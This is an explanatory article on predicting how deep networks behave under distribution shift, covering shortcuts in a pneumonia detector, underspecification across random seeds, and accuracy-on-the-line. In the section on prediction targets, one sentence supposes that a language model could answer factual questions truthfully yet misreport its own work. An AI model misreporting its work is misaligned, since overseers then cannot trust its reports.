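# Predicting how deep neural networks behave under distribution shift, and what interpretability contributes

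## Distribution shift and what it means to predict a network

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match the right answers on a collection of examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a network and the data it later receives. A network can do well on new examples similar to the original data and then behave unexpectedly after a shift. Some researchers try to predict these changes by studying only the network's outputs, while others study its internal computations, a field called interpretability.

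### A pneumonia detector at three hospitals

An early example from radiology is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They tested each network on the fifth of patients kept out of training and on hospitals that had supplied none of its training data.

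They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC-ROC), which is the chance that the network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on both hospitals' data scored 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Performance clearly fell in three of five such comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. The other two, both in Indiana, were inconclusive. There were only 39 pneumonia cases there, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

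The network that scored 0.931 on the pooled test scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, scores 0.861 on the pooled test. About nine in ten of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of those without it came from NIH. If each image with pneumonia is paired with each image without it, the rule orders nearly three quarters of the pairs correctly. Another quarter are ties, which count half.

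Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to predict which hospital an image came from. It identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame, but most regions of the image were enough by themselves to identify it. A network could therefore use the hospital as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

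The best evidence that the pneumonia networks used it comes from an experiment with the training data. The team assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on patients from Indiana.

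These networks are now out of date, but X-rays still carry site signatures. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network that could identify almost perfectly which of four public collections an X-ray came from. The loss of accuracy at new sites is less consistent. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six radiology models and found that all six performed somewhat worse on outside data. But when Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested an NIH-trained network at new sites, its AUC-ROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pair of figures covers only the findings that both sites label. The Hanoi labels came from the consensus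 of five radiologists and were probably cleaner.

Networks can also rank cases well but miss nearly all of them at a threshold that worked elsewhere. At Stanford, the same network still ranked cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) with an AUC-ROC of 0.83. But with the threshold that had suited NIH, the share of oedema cases it caught fell from 42% to under 1%.

### Kinds of shift

A network's training distribution describes how likely each kind of example is to come from the source of its training data. New data from that source are in-distribution, and data from a source that differs from it are out-of-distribution. These terms are relative to the network, so an Indiana X-ray is out-of-distribution for a network trained on Mount Sinai X-rays but in-distribution for one trained on Indiana X-rays.

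Write x for the input and y for the label, here the image and the presence of pneumonia. The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability of each pairing, and it splits into two factors:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), is how often each kind of image occurs, and the second, p(y|x), is how probable a label is given the image. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then works at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not. In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input calls for a different label. The hospitals in the pneumonia study differed in a similar way. The software that read Mount Sinai's reports marked pneumonia as present when a radiologist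 mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than NIH's.

To describe a change in how common the labels are, we factor the joint distribution the other way, as p(x,y) = p(y) p(x|y). In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which more people have the disease but it causes the same symptoms. The probability that a patient with given symptoms has pneumonia still changes. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. A patient with the shadow then has about an 11% chance of pneumonia at NIH's rate of 1.2%, and about an 84% chance at Mount Sinai's rate of 34.2%.

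A pure label shift does not change the AUC-ROC, because the measure compares one positive with one negative at a time, regardless of how many there are of each. Indiana's low rate of pneumonia therefore cannot by itself explain the fall from 0.931 to 0.815. Identifying the hospital helped the network rank the combined images from its own two hospitals, but it cannot help when all the images come from one. The network scored no higher than 0.815 on either of its own hospitals separately, so the drop is due more to an inflated score on the combined images than to Indiana.

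The mix of subgroups can change too. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, treat all data as a mixture of domains d, such as hospitals, cameras or regions, each with its own distribution P_d:

P_train = Σ q_d(train) P_d  and  P_test = Σ q_d(test) P_d

Here q_d is the share of the data that comes from domain d. If the test domains don't appear in the training data, the network faces an unseen domain, as in Indiana. If the domains are the same and only their shares differ, the shift is a subpopulation shift. One network that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Average accuracy can hide such gaps, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. *Change is Hard* (2023) also counts shortcuts as a subpopulation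 shift. In a shortcut, an attribute accompanies the label in the training data but not in the test data.

Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. Besides the differences in prevalence and labelling, Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than NIH's, and most of its images were portable scans of inpatients. Some shifts do little harm to performance. Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which performance fell substantially and left out others in which it did not, including one of road scenes from different places, so their benchmark can't be used to estimate how often shifts are harmless.

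### Why prediction is hard

The pneumonia networks had 6,963,081 weights each. Anyone with the file can print every weight and run the network on any image. The network is still opaque in the sense that nobody can derive its behaviour by inspecting the weights, such as whether it will rely on a metal token in the corner of the next hospital's images. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why some models do so well on new data.

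Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace the difficulty to the fact that developers design the training process, which in turn produces the mechanism. They also propose a practical definition of understanding a network, as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. By that standard, a persuasive explanation of a network's internals has little value until someone uses it to predict something.

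### Four things to predict

The word "predict" covers several tasks in this literature, and a method that succeeds at one may be no help with another.

The least ambitious goal is to predict average accuracy on new data, such as whether the pneumonia detector would score 0.8 or 0.6 at a fourth hospital. Researchers usually make such predictions for many models at once and compute the correlation between predicted and measured values. The correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. If every prediction is exactly ten points too high, the correlation is still 1, so the typical size of the error matters too.

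A second target is the generalization rule, the systematic rule a model follows on inputs where several rules that fit its training data disagree. "Look for cloudy lungs" and "look for signs of Mount Sinai" give the same answer on many training images but different answers for a Mount Sinai patient with healthy lungs. Many different learned functions can fit the training data and the usual test equally well. This is called underspecification, and it means the test score cannot show which rule a network follows. The natural score for a prediction method is how often it names the rule the network follows, checked on inputs where the rules conflict.

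The AUC-ROC can also measure how well a warning sign identifies individual wrong answers, with wrong answers as the positives. Chapagai and colleagues compared two warning signs for false alarms on X-rays. The first was the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the alarm threshold. The second was how concentrated a saliency map, a heatmap of the image regions that contributed most to the output, was on the chest. Confidence had a modest AUC-ROC of 0.61 to 0.69 across two networks and three sites. For the convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, the heatmap measure had an AUC-ROC of 0.484 at NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. A confident false alarm is based on what looks like strong evidence of disease, and that evidence is in the chest, as it is for a correct alarm.

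The broadest prediction target is a disposition, such as honesty in a language model. One input isn't enough to tell whether a model is honest. To test a prediction about honesty, researchers have to choose a range of situations, decide what counts as a lie in each, and compare the predicted rate of lying with the observed rate. The result can depend on which situations they choose, because a model might answer factual questions truthfully and still misreport its own work.

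Scoring a predictor fairly, whatever its target, requires held-out inputs or whole models that played no part in building it. The source of the held-out data also matters. Chapagai and colleagues fitted an error detector on half of their NIH test patients, with and without the heatmap. Adding the heatmap raised the AUC-ROC by 0.002 on the other half but lowered it by 0.023 in Hanoi. At NIH, heat concentrated on the chest had gone with slightly more errors, so the detector treated it as a sign of error. In Hanoi it went with fewer errors, a reversal that held-out NIH patients could not have revealed.

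### A vocabulary for looking inside

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next. In the convolutional network just described, the last block turns an X-ray into a 10 × 10 grid with 1,024 activations at each position.

Most current language models are Transformers. A Transformer splits its input into pieces, such as words or patches of an image, and computes activations for each. Components called attention heads move information between the pieces. For each piece, a head computes shares that add up to 1 and mixes in information from the pieces in those proportions. In "the nurse lost her keys", a head processing "her" might give "nurse" a share of 0.8 and spread the rest over the other words.

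A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes probes that distinguished word categories with 85.6% accuracy from the activations of a speech recognizer. Researchers could similarly train a probe on the pneumonia network's activations to predict which hospital an image came from. Success would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. The hospital detector that Zech and colleagues built was a separate network, so it shows only that the images contain the information.

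Ablation tests more directly whether the network uses a component. The researcher disables the component by setting its activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and measures how the output changes. If ablating everything the hospital probe relied on barely changes the pneumonia scores, the network probably doesn't depend on those activations, or at least can produce the same answer without them.

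Activation patching is a more precise intervention that replaces an activation with the one the same component produced on a different input. Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate it on a Transformer that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. They ran the network on a recording of a vacuum cleaner, saved the activations of one module in the first block, and inserted them while the network processed the sound of rain. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. An internal quantity is a causal variable of a stated algorithm when changing it alters the output as that algorithm implies.

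These methods need something to probe or patch, and single neurons may each respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations in terms of more convenient units. It takes a list of activations a and computes a longer list of features h, from which it rebuilds the original:

h = ReLU(Wa + b),  â = Vh + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In an invented example, the 1,024 activations at one corner of an X-ray might be represented as 3.1 times a "metal token" feature plus 0.8 times a "shoulder edge" feature, with thousands of other features at zero. The dictionary may not contain the feature a researcher is looking for.

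Findings about a network's internals can also fail to carry over to a new distribution. Cirillo and colleagues list poor performance under distribution shift among the limitations of these methods, and warn that a component that drives a behaviour on one set of inputs may have a negligible effect on another.

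## Networks with equal test scores that differ on new data

Because of underspecification, networks with equal scores on an in-distribution test can follow different rules. Researchers have demonstrated this by training the same network many times, changing only the random seed, and seeing which behaviours vary. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting values of some weights and the order of the examples.

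### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. Users then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies to judge whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The possible answers were entailment, contradiction and neutral. The copies all started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

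The 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 ordinary test examples. They also tended to agree on individual examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 examples and wrong on 526, and pairs of copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs that exposes crude rules a model might have learned. The lexical overlap heuristic, for example, is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. It often works, but it fails when the premise is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctor". HANS merges contradiction and neutral into one answer, so guessing scores 50%. A copy that always followed the heuristic would score 100% on the pairs where the heuristic works and 0% on the pairs where it fails.

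Where the heuristic works, every copy scored between 93% and 98%. Where it fails, scores ranged from 5% to 55%, and they varied even more for some sentence types:

| Why the hypothesis does not follow | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase misread | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause misread | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction misread | 12% | 45% | 72% |
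| Passive read as active | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The seed made a large difference for four of the five types, but nearly every copy failed on passives. Even the best copy scored only 55% across the whole category, so no copy had learned to reliably track who did what to whom, though some relied less on word overlap than others.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the loss surface. The loss, the number that training reduces, depends on all the weights. It probably has many local minima, settings where any small change to the weights makes the loss worse, and nothing in training favors one good minimum over another. Juneja and colleagues later examined the same 100 copies. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they found that the copies that handled word overlap correctly and those that didn't lie in separate basins.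 These are low-loss regions with higher loss between them, so the two groups had apparently learned different solutions.

### Stress tests on photographs and medical images

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that underspecification extends well beyond one language task. They tested whether networks with equal test scores are interchangeable, as developers often treat them. They trained networks that differed only in their random seeds, then ran stress tests, which evaluate networks on data chosen to probe a particular weakness.

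One group consisted of 50 copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, trained from different random seeds on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They averaged about 76% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places, the average fell to about 26%, but the standard deviation was only about 0.2 points. A large drop in accuracy therefore does not prove that the seed matters, because a shift can lower every copy's accuracy by nearly the same amount.

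The researchers repeated the tests on 30 larger networks of a type called BiT, which are trained on a much bigger image collection before ImageNet. These networks scored higher on every test, with about 86% on ordinary photographs. The standard deviation of their scores was again about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs, but it still rose on low-contrast images, to about 2 points.

Medical imaging networks show a similar pattern, though less consistently. Networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina performed almost equally on the ordinary test but differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Networks that classify skin conditions also differed in performance within groups of patients with the same skin type. Some of these groups were small, so sampling noise could account for part of that variation.

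D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the test and the real goal. The pneumonia detector had such a conflict, because its shortcut raised the ordinary test score and choosing the best-scoring network would favour the shortcut. Trying more seeds is unlikely to help there, so developers have to change the data or the training method. Under pure underspecification, some of the networks with equal test scores may already behave well on the new data, but developers cannot identify them from the ordinary test.

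### Why the ordinary test cannot settle it

An example from epidemiology shows how different explanations can fit the same data. In a standard model of an epidemic, people transmit the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for an average of D days. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. Suppose cases grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. Then β = 0.3 and D = 5 fit the data, and so do β = 0.15 and D = 20. The first pair implies that about 6% of the population is infected at the peak, and the second implies about 30%. More early case counts would not help to choose between them.

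Networks have millions or billions of adjustable weights, so they leave far more room for such ties. Let f and g be two networks and p the distribution that supplies both the training and the test data. Their accuracies can differ only because of inputs on which they give different answers:

|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f(x) ≠ g(x)), for x drawn from p

If f and g disagree on one input in a thousand, their accuracies on p differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice in most tests. But on a new distribution made up almost entirely of the inputs where they disagree, one network could be right nearly every time and the other wrong nearly every time.

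Chance partly determines which of the functions with equal test scores training produces, as the BERT copies show. Simplicity bias also plays a part, meaning that training tends to favour functions that rely on easily computed features, even when a more complicated rule fits equally well. Checking whether words recur is easier than working out a sentence's grammar, and the average BERT copy scored only 28% on examples where the two methods give different answers.

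The order in which language models learn also fits this account, because chance had little effect on the simplest regularity they learned and much more on what they learned next. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared copies of small models throughout training. Between about steps 16 and 256, the copies learned how often each word occurs, regardless of context, and their predictions became more alike. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context and their predictions moved apart, even though every copy kept improving at predicting text.

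A few labelled examples from the new source can indicate which network will do better on it. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, tried to rank models with similar training performance by how well they would do on shifted data. Feature attributions, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the answer, helped with the ranking. But measuring accuracy on the few examples was surprisingly hard to improve on, particularly when the designer knew little about the shift in advance.

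### How training data make the rule stable or unstable

The training data also affect how much a network's behavior on new data depends on chance. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied this with small Transformers that turn statements into questions. English speakers form these questions by moving the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" This rule is hierarchical because finding the main auxiliary requires the sentence's grammatical structure. A simpler linear rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

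Both rules gave the right answer to every question in the training data and the ordinary test. All the models scored 100% on the ordinary test. The out-of-distribution test contained only questions on which the rules disagreed, so a model that always followed the hierarchical rule would score 100% and one that always followed the linear rule would score 0%.

The models were also trained to copy statements, and the researchers used this second task to influence which rule the models learned without adding any unambiguous questions. Some statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, which linguists call centre embedding, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". In the other statements, extra clauses came at the end, so a model could predict most verbs from nearby words. When the training data had no centre-embedded statements, none of the models from the 50 seeds learned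 the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured it. A simplicity bias may explain both results, since the hierarchical rule is simpler for a model that has to keep track of nested clauses anyway.

Mixtures of the two kinds of statement produced inconsistent results. In some runs, accuracy on the unambiguous questions swung up and down throughout training, while accuracy on the ordinary test stayed steady. The researchers measured these swings as the average change between checkpoints, which they saved every 2,000 steps:

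TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|

Here Acc_t is the out-of-distribution accuracy at checkpoint t and |T| is the number of checkpoints. Stable runs, meaning those with little swing in this accuracy, always ended at either 0% or 100%. The proportions in the mixture changed the odds of each outcome, but two stable runs on the same mixture could still end with opposite rules. For an unstable run, the measured accuracy also depends on when training stops.

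The diversity of the copied statements, measured by the number of distinct grammatical structures, had a separate effect. With fewer than five structures, the models memorised them, which made training stable but gave the models no rule for unfamiliar structures. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more it reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. When 99% of the statements were of the simpler kind, the same three stages appeared as diversity increased, except that in the last one training settled on the linear rule. More diverse data can therefore make a network's behaviour more predictable without making it correct.

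With these results, a developer who knows the training data can predict which rule a network will probably learn, at least in this artificial language with a 72-word vocabulary. When the data don't determine the rule, predicting the outcome of a single run requires other information, such as the attention patterns that researchers later used on bracket-checking Transformers.

### Larger models

Larger models can follow a rule more consistently yet differ more from seed to seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, using the question task with 80 seeds per setting and a training mixture that mostly favoured the hierarchical rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70% on the unambiguous questions, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

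Scale helped more when there was a single skill to learn. The same researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. No one-layer model of any width succeeded, although these models were perfect on familiar lengths. Some deeper models succeeded and others failed, but most of the largest ones succeeded.

They also tried two sizes of Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model. They replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, then retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 10% questions, the retrained copies of the 0.5-billion-weight model split into two groups. One group almost never gave a valid answer, while the other did at least as well as guessing. Copies of the 1.5-billion-weight model consistently scored around or above the guessing rate. The larger model also trained for five passes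 through the data, compared with two for the smaller one, so size may not be the only cause of the difference. With fewer questions in the mix, copies of the larger model split into groups too.

Other studies measure variation on familiar kinds of data, and their results are mixed. Fehlauer and colleagues compared models trained from five random seeds at each size from 14 million to 410 million weights. Late in training, the larger models' predictions moved closer together again, while the smallest models' predictions ended about as far apart as they began. For rare words, predictions ended further apart than at the start. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that even at 410 million weights, the largest size in that comparison, two of nine additional seeds had sudden spikes in training loss and finished far from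 the rest.

Fine-tuning can reverse the pattern. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 points for the larger. Recent results for much bigger models are also mixed. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the scores of models trained to write code varied between seeds by 0.7 to 1 point at 7 billion weights and by about half a point or less at 32 billion. But in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-weight model had a standard deviation of 4.4 points in accuracy, more than the effect of any change to the data or method tried. All three resulting models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and at similar length.

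Both studies used only three seeds per setting, because training a large model repeatedly takes a lot of compute. With three runs, the 95% interval for that 4.4-point standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The evidence suggests that scale often reduces variation once a model can learn a skill reliably, but it gives little reason to expect runs to agree when two rules fit the training data.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the best constant guess

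Networks can behave more predictably when an input is unfamiliar in a general way. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, outputs often move towards a constant. This constant is close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input at all, which they call the optimal constant solution:

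f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i)

Here y_i are the N training labels and L is the loss. For an ordinary classifier, f* gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. With ten equally common classes, that is 10% each. For a network that predicts a number and its uncertainty, f* is the average label with a wide margin of error.

The researchers tested this on eight datasets. They trained networks on small photographs and tested them on corrupted versions, and trained others on ImageNet and tested them on sketches and artistic renditions. Three more datasets covered office objects in different visual styles and unfamiliar subtypes of living and non-living things. The last three were skin images from different countries, faces with added blur, and Amazon reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar the new data were, they trained a simple classifier to tell them from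 the training data. Across convolutional networks, Transformers, and three kinds of loss, outputs were generally closer to the constant when the new data were easier to tell from the training data.

The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers kept only the new reviews that the network misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the outputs closer to the constant.

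The explanation lies in how a layer combines its input with fixed numbers. A typical layer computes

σ(Wφ(x) + b)

where φ(x) are the activations from the previous layer, W is a matrix of weights, σ is a simple function such as ReLU, and b is a list of biases, which are the same for every input. Training tends to produce matrices that respond strongly to only a few directions in activation space, the ones that training examples use. An unfamiliar input produces activations that lie partly outside these directions, so Wφ(x) is smaller. The effect grows through the later layers until the biases largely determine the output. When the researchers set the activations in a late layer to zero, the remaining output was close to f*. They also proved, for a simplified class of deep ReLU networks, that outputs shrink when an input's activations fall outside a narrow set of directions.

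A developer can use this tendency to make a system more cautious. Suppose a system earns 1 point for naming the right one of ten classes, loses 4 for a wrong answer and gets 0 for abstaining. A blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average. If a network learns to predict the reward for each action, its best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As the inputs become less familiar, its predictions approach these values and the system abstains more often, whereas a classifier that always picks the most probable class still answers.

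Kang and colleagues compared the two approaches on four datasets. The approaches earned similar rewards on familiar data, and the reward predictor's advantage grew as the shift increased. The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline, though. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds 80%, so a developer could also have set the classifier to abstain below that level. The researchers used their method to show that the choice of loss affects what a system does on unfamiliar inputs, and did not present it as the best available.

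The finding applies to high-dimensional inputs, such as images and text, under covariate shift, but it has exceptions even there. When the researchers altered images of digits to fool a classifier, the activations grew and the outputs moved further from the constant. For a network that estimates age from faces, the outputs moved towards the constant when the images were blurred, but away from it when they contained speckled noise. Its age estimates rose as the noise increased, possibly because it treated rough texture as a sign of wrinkles.

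Shortcuts are a likely exception for the same reason. A HANS sentence uses ordinary words, and a chest X-ray from a new hospital may contain a familiar metal token. Such inputs can activate the directions the network learned in training and produce a confident wrong answer. In a concept shift, the input may not look unusual, because only its correct label has changed.

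## Predicting accuracy on new images from the outside

Researchers have tested predictions of average accuracy most thoroughly on image classifiers, because they can run hundreds of published networks on the same new photographs and compare each network's accuracy with the prediction. Nearly all the prediction methods use only the networks' outputs.

### Retests on new and altered photographs

ImageNet has more than 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both, called ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, by following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Miller, Taori and colleagues note in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that small differences in procedure were still enough to lower accuracy substantially.

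The simplest way to measure how much accuracy a network loses on new images is to subtract its accuracy on the new test from its accuracy on the original. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted trends to many networks' scores on original and new tests. By their trend, a network that is right on 76% of ImageNet's test photographs is right on about 64% of ImageNet-V2, a drop of 12 points. On CIFAR-10.1, the drop is about 7 points for a network that scores 95% on the original test and about 11 points for one that scores 85%. The highest-scoring networks lose the least, which suggests that the drop doesn't come mainly from years of tuning networks to the original test images, since such tuning should make those networks lose the most.

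Hendrycks and Dietterich altered the existing test photographs instead. Their ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise, blur and fog at five levels of severity. They score a network f on corruption c by comparing its error rates E with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE_c(f) = [E_1,c(f) + … + E_5,c(f)] / [E_1,c(AlexNet) + … + E_5,c(AlexNet)]

Suppose a network's error rates at the five levels of blur are 20%, 30%, 40%, 55% and 65%, and AlexNet's are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The network's corruption error is the ratio of the sums, 210/350, or 60%. Part of that advantage may come from being better on clean photographs, so a relative version subtracts each network's clean error rate from each of its blur error rates. If the clean rates are 15% for the network and 43% for AlexNet, the relative corruption error is 135/135, or 100%. The network makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on blurred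 images, but blur raises both error rates by the same amount on average.

A shift can also make a classifier's confidence misleading. A classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. The classifier is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the images where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. A simple check after a shift is to subtract accuracy from mean confidence. If the mean confidence on new images is 88% and the classifier is right on 70% of them, it is overconfident by 18 points. A difference of zero does not prove calibration, because overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others.

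Developers often correct overconfidence by temperature scaling. They divide the network's raw scores z by a number T before converting them to probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's probabilities using a number T, and a larger T makes them less extreme. Developers choose T on data from the original source, so the correction may not suit new data. Baek and colleagues measured the gap between mean confidence and true accuracy, with or without temperature scaling, whichever worked better. The average gap was 4.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 13.3 on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images where the test images come from a hospital that is not in the training data.

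### Accuracy on a line

Older theory gives only a loose guarantee about accuracy after a shift. It limits the change in accuracy to a distance d between the two distributions:

|acc_old(f) − acc_new(f)| ≤ d

If d is 0.5, a network with 95% accuracy on the old data could score anywhere from 45% to 100% on the new data. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on new data was much more regular than this range suggests. They trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on familiar and shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line after they rescaled both axes, a pattern they called accuracy-on-the-line.

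The rescaling uses Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its inverse, the probit, turns accuracies between 0 and 1 into numbers without upper or lower limits. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(acc_new) = a · Φ⁻¹(acc_old) + b

Suppose the slope a is 0.9 and the intercept b is −0.6. For a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645. The right-hand side is 0.9 × 1.645 − 0.6 ≈ 0.88, and Φ(0.88) is about 0.81, so the predicted accuracy on the new data is 81%. For a model with 85% accuracy, the same steps give about 63%.

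A simple model of the data shows why the probit might produce a straight line. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is yμ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier that answers with the sign of θ·x is right with probability

acc = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

If a shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, it multiplies every classifier's probit accuracy by α/γ, so all the classifiers lie on one line. If the shift instead adds more noise in some directions than in others, its effect depends on which directions each classifier uses, and the classifiers no longer lie on one line. Miller and colleagues proposed a model of this kind as a starting point for a theory. They used it to correctly identify a change in how noise varies across directions as one reason for the weak correlation when they added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images.

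R², the share of the variation in (rescaled) new accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line as deep networks. Changing a model's size, length of training or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

Networks with equal test scores can still differ on new data, which is called underspecification. These results seem to conflict with that partly because of the scale of the plots. Copies of ResNet-50 trained from different random seeds typically differed by a few points on pixelated photographs, which is hard to see on a plot of models that range from poor to excellent. But some shifts have no clear line at all. On Camelyon17, models with about 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%,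 which is guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging ten training runs per model did not remove this variation, and strong data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, only reduced it.

The line also provides a baseline for judging attempts to make networks more robust. Effective robustness is the accuracy a model achieves on new data beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

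ER(f) = acc_new(f) − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(acc_old(f)) + b)

On the invented line above, a model that scores 95% on familiar data and 86% on new data has an effective robustness of about 5 points. A model that scores 97% on familiar data and the same 86% on new data has almost none, because the line predicts 86% for it. Pretraining on other images sometimes moves models to a different line. On the wildlife camera photographs that Miller and colleagues studied, pretrained models followed a different trend from models trained from scratch. But on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the same line as the others.

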